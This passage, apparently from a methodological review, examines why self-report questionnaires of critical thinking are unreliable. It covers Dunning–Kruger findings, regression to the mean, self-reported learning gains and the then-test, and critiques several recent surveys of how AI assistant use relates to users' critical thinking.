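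Language learners get feedback whenever they use the language. Someone who orders soup in Portuguese and gets a salad knows that something went wrong. People who try to tell from a face whether somebody is lying seldom find out if they were right. Zell and Krizan think this lack of feedback is why people rate their own nonverbal skill so inaccurately.

Critical thinking, like lie detection, can give people misleading feedback about how well they did. For example, a man who is persuaded by a weak argument for a herbal cold remedy may recover within a week, as he would have without it, and conclude that he reasoned well. A statement such as "I am a good critical thinker" also combines features associated with low correlations between self-ratings and performance. It is general, it covers many skills, and most people have never taken a test of critical thinking. We should therefore expect a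 correlation closer to the .18 for general questions than to the overall average of .29. Because these features overlap and nobody has measured them together, we should not lower the estimate separately for each one.

Researchers could improve a questionnaire by asking people to estimate something definite, such as how many of 20 arguments they have just judged correctly. But people would have to judge the arguments first, and researchers could then score those answers instead of relying on the estimates.

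### Whether people rate themselves too highly

Most people think they are better than average. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, describe a survey of a million American students taking a college admission test, in which 70% rated themselves above average in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In a survey at the University of Nebraska, 94% of teaching staff rated themselves above-average teachers.

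These percentages do not prove that anyone is wrong, because most of a group can be better than average. If nine drivers have had no accidents and the tenth has had ten, nine out of ten are safer than average. Researchers avoid this problem by asking people for their percentile, the percentage of the group they do better than, because only half of a group can be above the 50th percentile. People overrate themselves on these questions too.

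Across 291 samples with more than 950,000 people, Zell and colleagues found that people rated themselves higher than the average person by 0.78 standard deviations. If these gaps follow a normal distribution, about 78 of every 100 people rate themselves above the average person. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, so people probably overstate their open-mindedness or fairness more than their test scores. It was also larger among European Americans than among East Asians. If American students have higher disposition scores than Chinese students, the difference may therefore reflect how generously they rate themselves.

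Such averages do not show which people overrate themselves. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that it is mostly the worst performers. They gave 45 psychology students at Cornell University a 20-question logical reasoning test taken from a preparation guide for the American law school admission test. The students then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and their percentile among their classmates, both on the test and in logical reasoning generally.

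| | Bottom quarter (11 students) | Top quarter (13 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile on the test | 12th | 86th |
| Estimated percentile on the test | 62nd | 68th |
| Estimated percentile for logical reasoning | 68th | 74th |
| Actual number correct | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Estimated number correct | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The weakest students thought they were well above average, and their estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were as high as the strongest students' estimates. The class's average estimate, 13.3 correct answers, was close to the actual average of 12.9. But individual students' estimates were only weakly related to their scores, with correlations no higher than .19.

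Kruger and Dunning attributed the pattern to what they called a dual burden. Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as noticing an ungrammatical one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and fail to see them. On this account, poor performers lack metacognitive skill, the ability to monitor their own thinking. Other researchers named the pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

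Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in problems that have a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. They gave 183 people eight of these problems online and asked how many they had solved. On average, people estimated 5.6 and solved 3.9. Those who solved two or fewer averaged 1.4 but estimated 4.8, which is 3.4 times their score. Overestimation shrank as scores rose, and people who solved seven or eight slightly underestimated themselves. A repeat with 341 people gave nearly identical results, including the 3.4 ratio among the lowest scorers.

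### The statistical objection

Low scorers would overestimate themselves even if nobody were biased. In a hypothetical large class, self-estimates and test scores are both normally distributed, with the same average and spread, so the class as a whole neither overrates nor underrates itself. The estimates correlate with the scores at .30, close to the figure from the meta-analyses.

The students in the bottom quarter have an average rank near the 12th percentile, and their scores average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. If self-estimates correlate .30 with scores, these students' self-estimates will average only .30 × 1.27 = 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, which is the 35th percentile. By the same calculation, the top quarter will place itself near the 65th. If students estimate their percentiles directly and the researcher averages those estimates, the figures are about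 the 39th and the 61st. The bottom quarter then appears to overestimate itself by 27 points, even though students in the class do not overrate themselves on average.

This is regression to the mean. When the correlation is low, most of the variation in self-estimates comes from things other than the score, such as modesty, mood or last year's grades. Students chosen for extreme scores will be much less extreme on those other things, so their estimates fall closer to the middle. If the correlation were 0, every quarter of the class would place itself at the 50th percentile on average.

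Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and argued that regression alone would make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, when the bottom quarter's were much larger. But regression could still produce this difference when combined with people's tendency to think they are better than average. If everyone adds a few points to an unbiased estimate, the bottom quarter's overestimate grows and the top quarter's underestimate shrinks.

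*The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports that, across its studies, the bottom quarter overestimated itself by 37 percentile points and the top quarter underestimated itself by 20. A general overestimate of about 9 points combined with a pull towards the middle of about 29 points at each end would produce both numbers, and that pull is close to the 27 points in the imaginary class. The combination also comes close to the Cornell results. The bottom quarter there placed itself at the 62nd percentile on the test. Given the spread of those students' estimates and their weak correlation with scores, we would expect it to place itself between the 57th and 60th percentiles even if it had no special lack of insight.

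The ends of the scale have a similar effect. A student who will score 3 out of 100 can guess at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) built a model in which students make random errors but cannot go past the limits of the scale. They fitted it to data from 665 economics students in Moscow who had predicted their marks in a statistics exam, and it reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. Their conclusion that the effect needs no psychological explanation is too strong, because a good fit shows only that random errors and a limited scale could be enough to produce it.

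The students in their data did not overestimate their marks overall. They predicted their marks halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three marks. Over four years, the average prediction was 38.6 and the average mark was 39.8. In three of the years, students predicted about three or four marks too few on average. In the other year, when the average mark fell to 33.3, they predicted five too many. Average predictions stayed between 37.5 and 39.3, while average marks varied by almost ten. Whether a group seems overconfident may therefore depend on how hard the test is.

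### What survives the objection

Low scorers' self-ratings are inaccurate even if regression to the mean explains why they overestimate themselves. In the class with no general bias, a student in the bottom quarter who places herself at the 35th percentile is still wrong, and an adviser who relies on her self-rating will miss that she needs help.

Regression also cannot explain an overestimate by a whole group, because pulling estimates towards the middle leaves the average unchanged. People in Pennycook and colleagues' first study thought they had solved 5.6 problems on average when they had solved 3.9, so they were overconfident as a group. Problems with a tempting wrong answer are well suited to producing this overconfidence. Even so, Pennycook and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were only 82% confident, compared with 97% on a version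 without the tempting answer. They seem to have felt some doubt but not acted on it.

The best evidence for the dual burden is a training experiment by Kruger and Dunning. They gave 140 students ten logic problems about cards. In one, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems and thought they had solved 5.5. A random half of all the students then received about ten minutes of training in solving such problems, while the rest did an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone reviewed their own answers and estimated their scores again. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their estimates from 5.3 to 1.0,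 and untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Regression would have affected both groups equally, so the training must have made the difference. Learning how to solve the problems let students see that they had failed to solve them. This was an extreme case, though, because all ten problems depended on the same piece of logic. Everyone in the top quarter solved all ten, and a student with the wrong idea could apply it to every problem without noticing the mistake. Ten minutes of teaching is unlikely to improve self-assessment as much in someone who misjudges newspaper articles.

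People may also overestimate their ability partly because they want to feel competent. In an experiment reported in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015), people solved visual puns and then received information that made the task seem more or less relevant to them. Poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. The information came after the puns, so it cannot have affected their performance.

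The claim that poor performers are unusually unaware of their mistakes has held up less well. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested 151 university students and graduates on puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. They fixed their main analyses before collecting the data. The first 48 puzzles measured skill, and participants rated their confidence after each of the next 90. If the same puzzles had been used for both, bad luck on them could have put a person in the bottom group and also made her estimate look too high.

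Less skilled people showed the familiar pattern of overestimating themselves more, but they were less confident than skilled people. Skilled people were much surer when they were right, although everyone was about equally unsure when they were wrong. Less skilled people did find it harder to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual burden predicts. However, they had less information to judge by because they understood less about the puzzles, and they used that information as efficiently as skilled people did. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that nearly all of the overestimation came from the low scores themselves. Differences in metacognition, if anything, slightly reduced it.

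This is strong evidence against the dual burden for pattern puzzles, but weaker evidence against it for problems that tempt people into a particular mistake, where someone may be confident in a wrong answer. Defenders of the original explanation replied to a similar criticism in The Psychologist that the effect persists, though it is somewhat smaller, when researchers sort students by their grades in earlier courses. But McIntosh and colleagues, who dispute the explanation, also found the effect when they measured skill separately.

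Another test is whether low scorers' estimates are more scattered than high scorers', as they should be if low scorers have less insight. In 2020 Gignac and Zajenkowski reported that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own by similar amounts. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes this result to how they recoded people's answers, so the question remains open.

### Overestimation in questionnaires about thinking

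Pennycook and colleagues also gave their participants a version of the Need for Cognition Scale with one part about ability, which has statements such as "I am much better at figuring out things logically than other people", and another about willingness to think hard. If the scale measured how people think, it should correlate more strongly with their scores on the eight problems than with their guesses about those scores.

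The ability part of the scale did not track actual performance more closely than it tracked people's estimates of their performance. In the first study, it correlated at .35 with the number of problems people thought they had solved and at .24 with the number they had solved, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second study, both correlations were .20. The willingness part correlated about equally with estimated and actual scores in the first study (.23 and .22), and slightly more with actual scores (.19) than with estimated ones (.13) in the second. A high score on such a scale therefore indicates people's belief that they reason well about as strongly as it indicates their actual reasoning ability.

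Pennycook and colleagues go further and argue that poor reasoners exaggerate how analytical they are. For this they used a second reasoning test, with 16 problems. They put everyone's results on a common scale and subtracted the questionnaire score from the score on the eight problems. The difference correlated at .172 with the second test, which they interpret as a Dunning–Kruger effect in the questionnaire. But this number follows from correlations they had already reported. For two standardised scores, A and B, and a third score, C:

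correlation of (A − B) with C = (*r*AC − *r*BC) / √(2 − 2*r*AB)

The two tests correlated at .411, and the questionnaire correlated at .202 with the first test and .194 with the second. The formula gives (.411 − .194) / √(2 − 2 × .202) = .172, the published figure. Any questionnaire that correlates less strongly with two tests than they correlate with each other will produce a positive result, so this result is not evidence that poor reasoners exaggerate more than other people who know equally little about their own reasoning.

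### The bias blind spot

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named the bias blind spot. Zell and Krizan cite it as one reason people don't realise their self-ratings are skewed, and add that people have no access to many of the processes that shape their judgements. For example, a manager who favours a candidate from her old university can look for favouritism in her reasoning and find only the candidate's merits, yet recognise a colleague's favouritism from the pattern of his choices.

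In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known reasoning biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Most participants thought others were more prone, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Those with higher cognitive ability had no smaller a blind spot and, if anything, a slightly larger one. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

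This is a problem for any questionnaire that asks about bias directly, as the Georgia inventory does. People who have looked for bias in their own thinking and found none will say that they keep it out of their decisions. More able people tend to rate their numerical or foreign language ability higher, with good reason, but an intelligent respondent's high rating for avoiding bias may be no more informative than anyone else's.

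## Whether people can report changes in their own thinking

Researchers often ask people whether their critical thinking has improved after a course or several months of using new software. To answer, people have to judge how well they think now, remember how well they thought before, and compare the two, whereas rating their current thinking requires only the first step. Few people keep a record of how well they reasoned last year, so they have to reconstruct their earlier level.

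Subtracting a student's earlier self-rating from her later one removes only the error that is the same in both. A student who overrates herself by 10 points out of 100 both times still gets the difference right. But if each rating is typically 10 points off and the two errors are unrelated, the difference will typically be about 14 points off (the square root of 10² + 10²), which would hide a real improvement of 5 points.

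People report facts about themselves accurately when they have something definite to remember. Culver, Bowman and Pascarella (2021), in *How Students' Intellectual Orientations and Cognitive Reasoning Abilities*, cite a meta-analysis in which students' self-reported grades correlated with official records at .84, and their self-reported SAT scores at .82. They describe answering a survey question as four steps: working out what it means, retrieving relevant memories, judging whether those memories are complete, and choosing an option. Each step is easy for a question about grades, but a question about how much someone has learned is vague, calls for memories that few people have, and has one answer that plainly looks best.

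Two large American surveys word the question differently, as Bowman (2011) notes in *Promoting Participation in a Diverse Democracy*. The College Senior Survey asks whether students' skills are stronger or weaker "compared with when you first entered this college". The National Survey of Student Engagement asks how far "your experience at this institution contributed to your knowledge, skills, and personal development". The second question is harder because a student also has to work out how much she would have changed without the college.

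Nearly all students say they have made progress. In HERI's *AAC&U Liberal Education & America's Promise (LEAP) Outcomes*, which summarises a 2010 survey of first-year students, 92% said their general knowledge had become stronger or much stronger, and fewer than 1% said it had become weaker. In Wabash College's *2011 College Senior Survey*, 97% of its graduating seniors said their problem-solving skills had become stronger or much stronger, as did about 91% at comparison colleges. These students may well be right, but when almost everyone chooses one of two options, the answers can hardly distinguish those who improved a lot from those who improved a little.

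### Reported gains and tested gains

The education researcher Nicholas Bowman has done much of the work on whether students accurately report their own gains. For *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?* (2010), he followed more than 3,000 students through their first year and compared the gains they reported with gains he calculated by measuring the same qualities twice. Some of his measures were objective, and others were students' ratings of themselves at the time. Across several outcomes, the correlations between reported and calculated gains were small or practically zero.

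Older students were little better at reporting how much their thinking had changed. The Cavalier Daily's *Seniors mistake cognitive gains* (2011) describes Bowman's study of more than 2,200 students at 17 colleges, who took tests as first-years in 2006 and again as seniors in 2010. The gains they reported had little correlation with their gains on the tests, and the match was worst for critical thinking and moral reasoning. It was somewhat better for self-understanding, and at liberal arts and more selective colleges. In *Validity of College Self-Reported Gains at Diverse Institutions* (2011), Bowman also found that the match varied by type of college, but not enough to justify using reported gains in place of measured growth.

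The tests deserve some of the blame for these low correlations. If a test has the same reliability and spread on both occasions, the reliability of the gain is:

reliability of gain = (reliability of test − correlation between the two scores) / (1 − correlation between the two scores)

The critical thinking test in the Wabash National Study, which supplied the data on seniors, has a reliability of about .85. If students' first and second scores correlate at .75, the reliability of their gains is (.85 − .75) / (1 − .75) = .40. Even if students reported their improvement with perfect accuracy, their reports would correlate at about .63 with their tested gains, and a true correlation of .30 would show up as .19. Gains this unreliable can make a modest relationship look negligible but would not hide a strong one.

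Reported and tested growth can also be compared without ranking individual students by their gains. In *The Impact of Faculty Teaching Practices*, Shim and Walczak (2012) examined which kinds of teaching went with more growth among 1,181 first-year students at 17 of the Wabash colleges. They analysed reported growth and scores on the 32-question test separately, allowing for the students' earlier scores. If reported growth were a good substitute for tested growth, both analyses should link the same practices to more growth.

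| Practice, per step up in frequency | Change in the odds of reporting the most growth rather than the least | Change in test score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that require students to integrate ideas | +130% | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Challenging questions in class | +98% | +0.55 |
| Feedback from teachers | +71% | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Explanations of abstract concepts | +60% | +0.27 (not significant) |
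| Well-organised presentations by teachers | +48% | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Tasks that require comparing and contrasting | +45% | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Group projects | −15% (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Class presentations by students | −36% | −0.12 (not significant) |

Challenging questions were the only practice associated with more growth on both students' reports and the test. Integrating ideas had the strongest link with reported growth, but students who did more of it had, if anything, slightly lower test scores. A college that relied on students' reports would have invested in several practices with no detectable effect on test scores.

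Shim and Walczak suggest that the students may have had in mind kinds of thinking that the test leaves out, such as creativity. The students also reported how often their teachers did each of these things, and a less favourable possibility is that those who enjoyed their year remembered both more feedback and more growth. Culver and colleagues found some evidence for this sort of halo effect in students' reports about teaching.

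Some researchers are more positive about reported gains. Shim and Walczak cite earlier studies with moderate correlations, and Culver and colleagues note that McCormick and McClenney consider many criticisms of college surveys narrow or unfounded. The evidence against reported gains is also less varied than it looks, because several of the articles analyse the same Wabash data.

### How students arrive at an answer

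Supporters of self-reported gains point out that answers differ between fields of study in the way one would expect. Porter (2013), in *Self-Reported Learning Gains*, shows how this could happen even if students cannot tell how much they have learned. He uses the belief-sampling model, in which people have no stored answer to such a question and build one from whatever relevant thoughts come to mind. For example, an engineering student asked how much her quantitative skills have improved may think of her many mathematics courses and answer "very much", while a history student thinks of fewer and answers "some". The averages for the two fields would then differ in the expected direction even if the engineering student had learned little in those courses. Porter tested four predictions of this theory on Wabash data from 2006 to 2009 and found little evidence that self-reported gains are valid.

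When people report changes in their own thinking, they may rely partly on a general belief about what changes people. Students tend to see college as a time of development, so they can infer that they have developed without remembering how they used to think. Bowman and Hill (2011), in *Measuring how college affects students*, found that the wish to look good and a general tendency to report gains, whatever the question is about, also influenced first-year students' answers.

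People can also base a report of change on a recent experience instead of a memory of the change. For *Peer Led Team Learning in Introductory Biology*, researchers gave student tutors a critical thinking test at the start and end of a semester and asked how their skills had changed. Most tutors who thought they had done better on the second test said their skills had improved, and those who thought they had done the same or worse generally said their skills had not changed. But some attributed a better result to remembering the questions, and others attributed a worse one to tiredness.

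### Students do improve

Students who say they have improved may still be right. Huber and Kuncel concluded in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis of gains over various periods of college, that critical thinking skills and dispositions improve substantially over a normal college experience. The growth may be slow, since tested critical thinking rose by less than 1% in the first year of the Wabash National Study.

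Most seniors who report progress are therefore probably right about its direction, even though their answers say little about who progressed most.

Huber and Kuncel also found that teaching critical thinking across a whole curriculum does not necessarily produce additional long-term gains. If a college introduces such a programme and then asks its seniors whether their thinking has improved, most will say yes, but most could truthfully have said the same without the programme.

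### When training raises the standard

A researcher can spare people the effort of remembering by asking them to rate their present thinking before a course and again after it, and then doing the subtraction herself. This works only if they use the same standard both times. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, describes what happens when the training changes the standard itself. Suppose a student rates from 0 to 10 how well she finds flaws in arguments, and bases her rating on the share of the flaws in a long article that she thinks she can find:

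| | Flaws she finds | Flaws she believes are there | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| After the course | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| After the course, looking back at her earlier self | 8 | 20 | 4 |

After the course, she finds 50% more flaws than she did before, but she lowers her self-rating from 8 to 6 because the course taught her how many she had been missing. Anyone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the course had made her thinking worse.

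Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force communication workshop that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. Howard points out that a control group does not solve this problem, because only the people who receive the training change the standard they use to rate themselves.

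His remedy is the retrospective pretest, or then-test. After the course, participants rate themselves both as they are now and as they were before it, so they apply the new standard to both ratings. In the example, the student gives a 6 for now and a 4 for before the course, which correctly shows an improvement. UW-Madison Division of Extension (2021) recommends the method to evaluators of educational programmes as a way to reduce or eliminate response shift.

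Kruger and Dunning's training experiment offers some support for the then-test, in which people rate their earlier thinking after training. The weakest students judged their earlier answers far more accurately once they had learned how to solve the problems. But they had those answers in front of them, while people taking a then-test usually have to rely on memory.

### The then-test's own bias

People who expect a course to help can remember their earlier selves as worse than they were, which makes the course look helpful. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, describe a trial in which students reported considerable improvement on a then-test after an ineffective course. People who have worked hard may also underrate their earlier selves to justify the effort.

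Schiekirka and colleagues compared the then-test with a real pretest among 83 German medical students on a six-week heart and lung course. The students rated 33 statements, such as one about knowing the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease, from 1 (fully agree) to 6 (completely disagree). For 26 of the 33, they rated their earlier knowledge lower in retrospect than they had at the time, but the average difference was only 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers expressed the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

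gain = (average rating before − average rating after) / (average rating before − 1) × 100%

The average gain was 58.9% with the real pretest and 62.2% with the then-test, and both methods ranked the 33 topics in almost the same order (*r* = .975).

The size of the difference depended on the topic. Students' average rating for influenza went from 2.87 at the time to 3.81 in retrospect, meaning they decided they had known less than they thought. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the average went from 5.90 to 5.51, meaning they decided they had known slightly more. One likely reason is that most people think they know something about flu before they study it, but few think this about pericarditis. Critical thinking is more like flu in this respect. It also has no equivalent of the five risk factors, so the standard people use to rate themselves can shift more, and the close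 agreement in this study may not apply to critical thinking.

People who rate their earlier thinking lower in retrospect may now be judging by a better standard, or they may want to see progress. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) call the choice between a self-rating at the start and the then-test a "validity conundrum". The then-test may be better if participants knew too little about the quality at the start to rate themselves on it. *Back to the future*, a commentary on the method, accepts that response shift exists but argues that it does not always occur and that the then-test often introduces new problems. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right in a given case. Scored tests before and after the course can, but they also show whether people improved, so a researcher who has them does not need the then-test for that.

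### Learning or satisfaction

When people report progress, they may partly be reporting how they feel about the course. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis of how people in education and workplace training rate their own knowledge. Self-ratings correlated most strongly with motivation and satisfaction, and only moderately with what people had learned. Practice and feedback strengthened the correlation with learning, but it remained weaker than the correlation with motivation. Sitzmann and colleagues recommend that organisations rely less on self-assessment when evaluating their courses.

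The moderate correlation means self-ratings carry some information about learning. But if a training company changes its course and participants' self-ratings rise, the company can't tell from the ratings whether people learned more or enjoyed the course more. Most of this research concerns how much people think they know now. A question about change also requires them to remember how much they knew before, so there is no reason to expect more accurate answers to it.

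### Asking whether a tool has changed how people think

It is even harder for people to report, in a single survey, whether a tool such as an AI assistant has changed their thinking. They have to remember how they thought before they had the tool, compare that with how they think now, and separate the tool's effect from that of a new job, another year of study or getting older. In *Can College Students Accurately Assess What Affects Their Learning and Development?*, Bowman and Seifert tested a similar ability in more than 3,000 students and found them fairly inaccurate about how their experiences with teachers and other students had affected them.

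Reports of improvement and reports of decline are both hard to interpret. A user who says the tool has improved her thinking may mostly be pleased with it. One who says his thinking has got worse may have read that such tools make people lazy, or he may have become more careful and started noticing mistakes he used to miss. If 60% of users report a decline, that is a measure of what they believe about their thinking. It is useful for predicting whether they will keep using the tool, but it doesn't establish that anyone reasons worse.

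To measure the change itself, researchers need to test people before they start using the tool and again later, and do the same with similar people who do not use it. If most people already have the tool, it is too late for the first test, but researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of a group to work without it for a month and then test everyone. This measures the effect of giving the tool up, which may differ from the effect of starting to use it.

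## How surveys of AI users reworded the questions

Many researchers studying how AI assistants affect critical thinking have reworded an existing questionnaire or framework. Their versions change what respondents think critically about, the period respondents describe, whether they rate ability or effort, and whose thinking they rate. Evidence that a questionnaire is valid applies to its original wording, so researchers have to collect some of that evidence again after any of these changes.

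### From information in general to AI output

The simplest change is to replace "information" with "information from AI". Cong-Lem, in *Exploring Human–AI Distributed Critical Thinking (HADCT)*, did this for Vietnamese students of English, starting from a general questionnaire by Imjai and colleagues. Three statements changed as follows:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "You always verify the accuracy and the sources of information before using it" | "I always verify the sources of information provided by AI tools before using them" |
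| "You consistently analyse complex data and always identify the relationships between different data sets" | "I can identify logical inconsistencies in AI-generated responses" |
| "You are willing and interested in experimenting with new problem-solving methods" | "I reflect on how much I rely on AI tools and adjust my approach…" |

The reworded statement about verifying sources still describes the same habit but applies it to fewer things. The statement about data originally described a habit, but adding "I can" made it about ability. The two statements in the last pair have almost nothing in common, since a student may love trying new methods and never think about how much she relies on AI. Evidence that the original statement measured open-mindedness therefore doesn't help interpret the new one.

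Even the statement about sources has become harder to interpret. Two equally careful students could answer it differently if one asks an AI assistant for the causes of a war, which she can verify, and the other only asks it to correct her commas, which leaves her nothing to verify. "Always" is therefore no longer clearly the best answer.

Cong-Lem gave 12 statements to 100 students, 83 of them in their first year, and obtained an alpha of .93. The statements formed three factors: analytical reasoning, source verification and self-regulation. These factors correlated at .81 to .83, so the scale hardly separates students who are good at verifying from those who are good at analysing. Cong-Lem then dropped the three statements in the table and confirmed the structure of the remaining nine on the same 100 students, so the good fit (CFI = .97) needs to be repeated with new data.

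Cong-Lem argues that general tests such as the Watson-Glaser appraisal leave out skills that AI users need, including spotting bias and verifying sources. That is a good reason to develop a new measure. But the students did not take a scored test of those skills either, so it is unknown whether those who said they could find inconsistencies in AI answers can do so.

Cong-Lem and three co-authors later tested a shorter, eight-statement scale on 233 Vietnamese learners of English. Its alpha was .90, and they compared its scores with students' confidence in using AI tools, which is also self-rated. Lau (2025) also defines critical thinking in AI use as a disposition, one that includes verifying AI output and understanding where models fail. The next section covers how Lau's scale compares with actual fact-checking.

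### From a lasting habit to one piece of work

Disposition questionnaires ask what people usually do, which requires them to average over occasions they may barely remember. Some researchers who study AI users ask about a single task instead. Hou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, wrote a questionnaire for students to complete after a group activity. It covers four ways of using AI:

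- reflective use, such as revising a prompt or using AI to improve one's own draft
- cautious use, such as looking for errors and discarding some of the output
- thoughtless use, such as pasting in the task description and copying out the answer
- collaborative use, such as discussing the output with other students

The students, in their first or second year of university, designed a 3D maze in one activity and drafted a policy in another. Their scores for reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI were all higher for the maze. A student's score therefore depends partly on the task, so measuring general habits would require asking about several tasks. The result also suggests that reflective and thoughtless use are not opposites. A student might paste in the task description without thinking and then carefully revise the AI's answer.

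Asking about one task lets researchers check the answers. Hou and colleagues compared some answers with the groups' chat histories, which they could not have done for statements about what a person usually does. However, they checked only high-scoring groups, and they list checking other students as future work. Students who did badly may describe their AI use least accurately.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about both habits and single tasks. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, including teachers, nurses and programmers. Each person described three pieces of work they had done with AI, which gave 936 usable examples. For each example, the researchers asked whether the person had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" when doing the task with AI. The answer was yes for 555 examples,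 or 59%.

The words "ever" and "any" make it easy to say yes, since one glance at the output might count. The researchers first showed all respondents examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email. The examples gave them a shared definition, which most questionnaires don't provide, but may also have led some to count ordinary proofreading.

The same workers rated four statements about their habits, including "I often reflect on my actions". Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 68% higher odds of reporting critical thinking in a given example. The answers about habits and tasks therefore agree to some extent, although each worker gave both on the same form.

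### From ability to effort

Lee and colleagues based their other main question on Bloom's taxonomy, a list educators use to describe what students should be able to do, from recalling facts to judging the quality of work. They turned its six categories into questions about effort, asking workers to rate on a five-point scale whether each activity took more or less effort with AI than without it. Workers could also mark an activity as irrelevant to the task.

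| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and translating ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Solving problems | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

These figures do not measure how well anyone thought. A worker may spend less effort on checking because the AI's answer was good, because the AI did some of the checking, or because she did not bother. Lee and colleagues list similar possibilities. They also noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort on critical thinking, most often when those participants were satisfied with the AI's answer. Workers also had to compare doing the task with AI to doing it without, so response shift may have affected their answers.

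The workers' comments help explain why evaluation differs from the other activities. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for laws relevant to a case found that it made some up, so he had to check its answers by hand. A worker's mood would probably affect all six ratings, so it cannot easily explain why evaluation stands out. Comparisons between activities are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage in the table.

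For each one-point increase in a worker's confidence that AI could do the task, on a scale of 1 to 5, the odds of reporting critical thinking fell by half. A worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance at one point higher. The odds rose by about 30% for each one-point increase in workers' confidence in their own ability to do the task. Users who are confident in AI may be neglecting to check its work, or they may be giving it easy tasks that need little checking. One participant saw no need for critical thinking when asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, and he may have been right. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

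The paper's main title refers to the "impact" of generative AI on critical thinking, but its subtitle describes the findings more accurately, as "Self-Reported Reductions in Cognitive Effort". The survey provides no evidence on whether the workers' critical thinking ability has declined.

### From the respondent's thinking to the AI's

Oliveira, Tavares and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Minds*, changed the questions most, by asking people to rate ChatGPT instead of themselves. They gave 931 university students in Portugal and Poland a reworded version of the Marmara Critical Thinking Dispositions Scale, which covers reasoning, reaching judgements, searching for evidence, searching for truth, open-mindedness and systematicity. The students' ratings of ChatGPT were moderately positive overall, highest for systematicity and closest to neutral for searching for truth.

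The new scale has the same six headings as the old one but measures something else. Students who rate themselves are each rating a different person, so differences between their scores may reflect real differences in disposition. When they all rate ChatGPT, they are rating more or less the same thing, so most of the variation in scores must come from differences among the students, such as how much they trust it or what they have used it for. A high average also does not mean that ChatGPT is systematic, since students may be judging by its neat headings and numbered lists. Validity evidence for the original scale therefore does not apply to the new one.

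Oliveira and colleagues expect students who think ChatGPT reasons well to use their own judgement less. They reworded the questions so that teachers could identify those students before introducing AI in class. Researchers can find out what students believe about ChatGPT by asking them. To show that these beliefs lead to overreliance, in which people accept AI advice more than its accuracy warrants, they would also have to observe what students do with its answers.

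### Gerlich's survey of AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom for *AI Tools in Society* and concluded that frequent AI users are weaker critical thinkers. Gerlich recruited the participants through social media and asked them 23 questions, most of them on a six-point scale. Five questions were about AI use, five were about cognitive offloading (using aids such as search engines and smartphones to save mental effort), and eight were about critical thinking.

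Gerlich says these eight questions draw on the Halpern assessment and on self-report measures by Terenzini and colleagues. The Halpern assessment is a scored test, but all eight of Gerlich's questions are self-ratings. Respondents rate, for example, how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news, and how often they "reflect on the biases in [their] own thinking when making decisions". Because of the bias blind spot, people's answers about their own bias may be a poor measure of how biased they are.

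Four of the eight questions mention AI tools, so the score depends on AI use as well as on thinking. One asks how often respondents question the motives behind information from AI tools. A person who never uses AI would have to answer "never", and so would a user who believes all the information the tools provide.

The questions about AI use also overlap with those about critical thinking:

| Question about AI use | Question about critical thinking |
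|---|---|
| "I often cross-check information provided by AI tools with other sources" | "I compare multiple sources of information before forming an opinion based on AI recommendations" |
| "I trust the recommendations provided by AI tools" | "I question the assumptions underlying the information provided by AI tools" |

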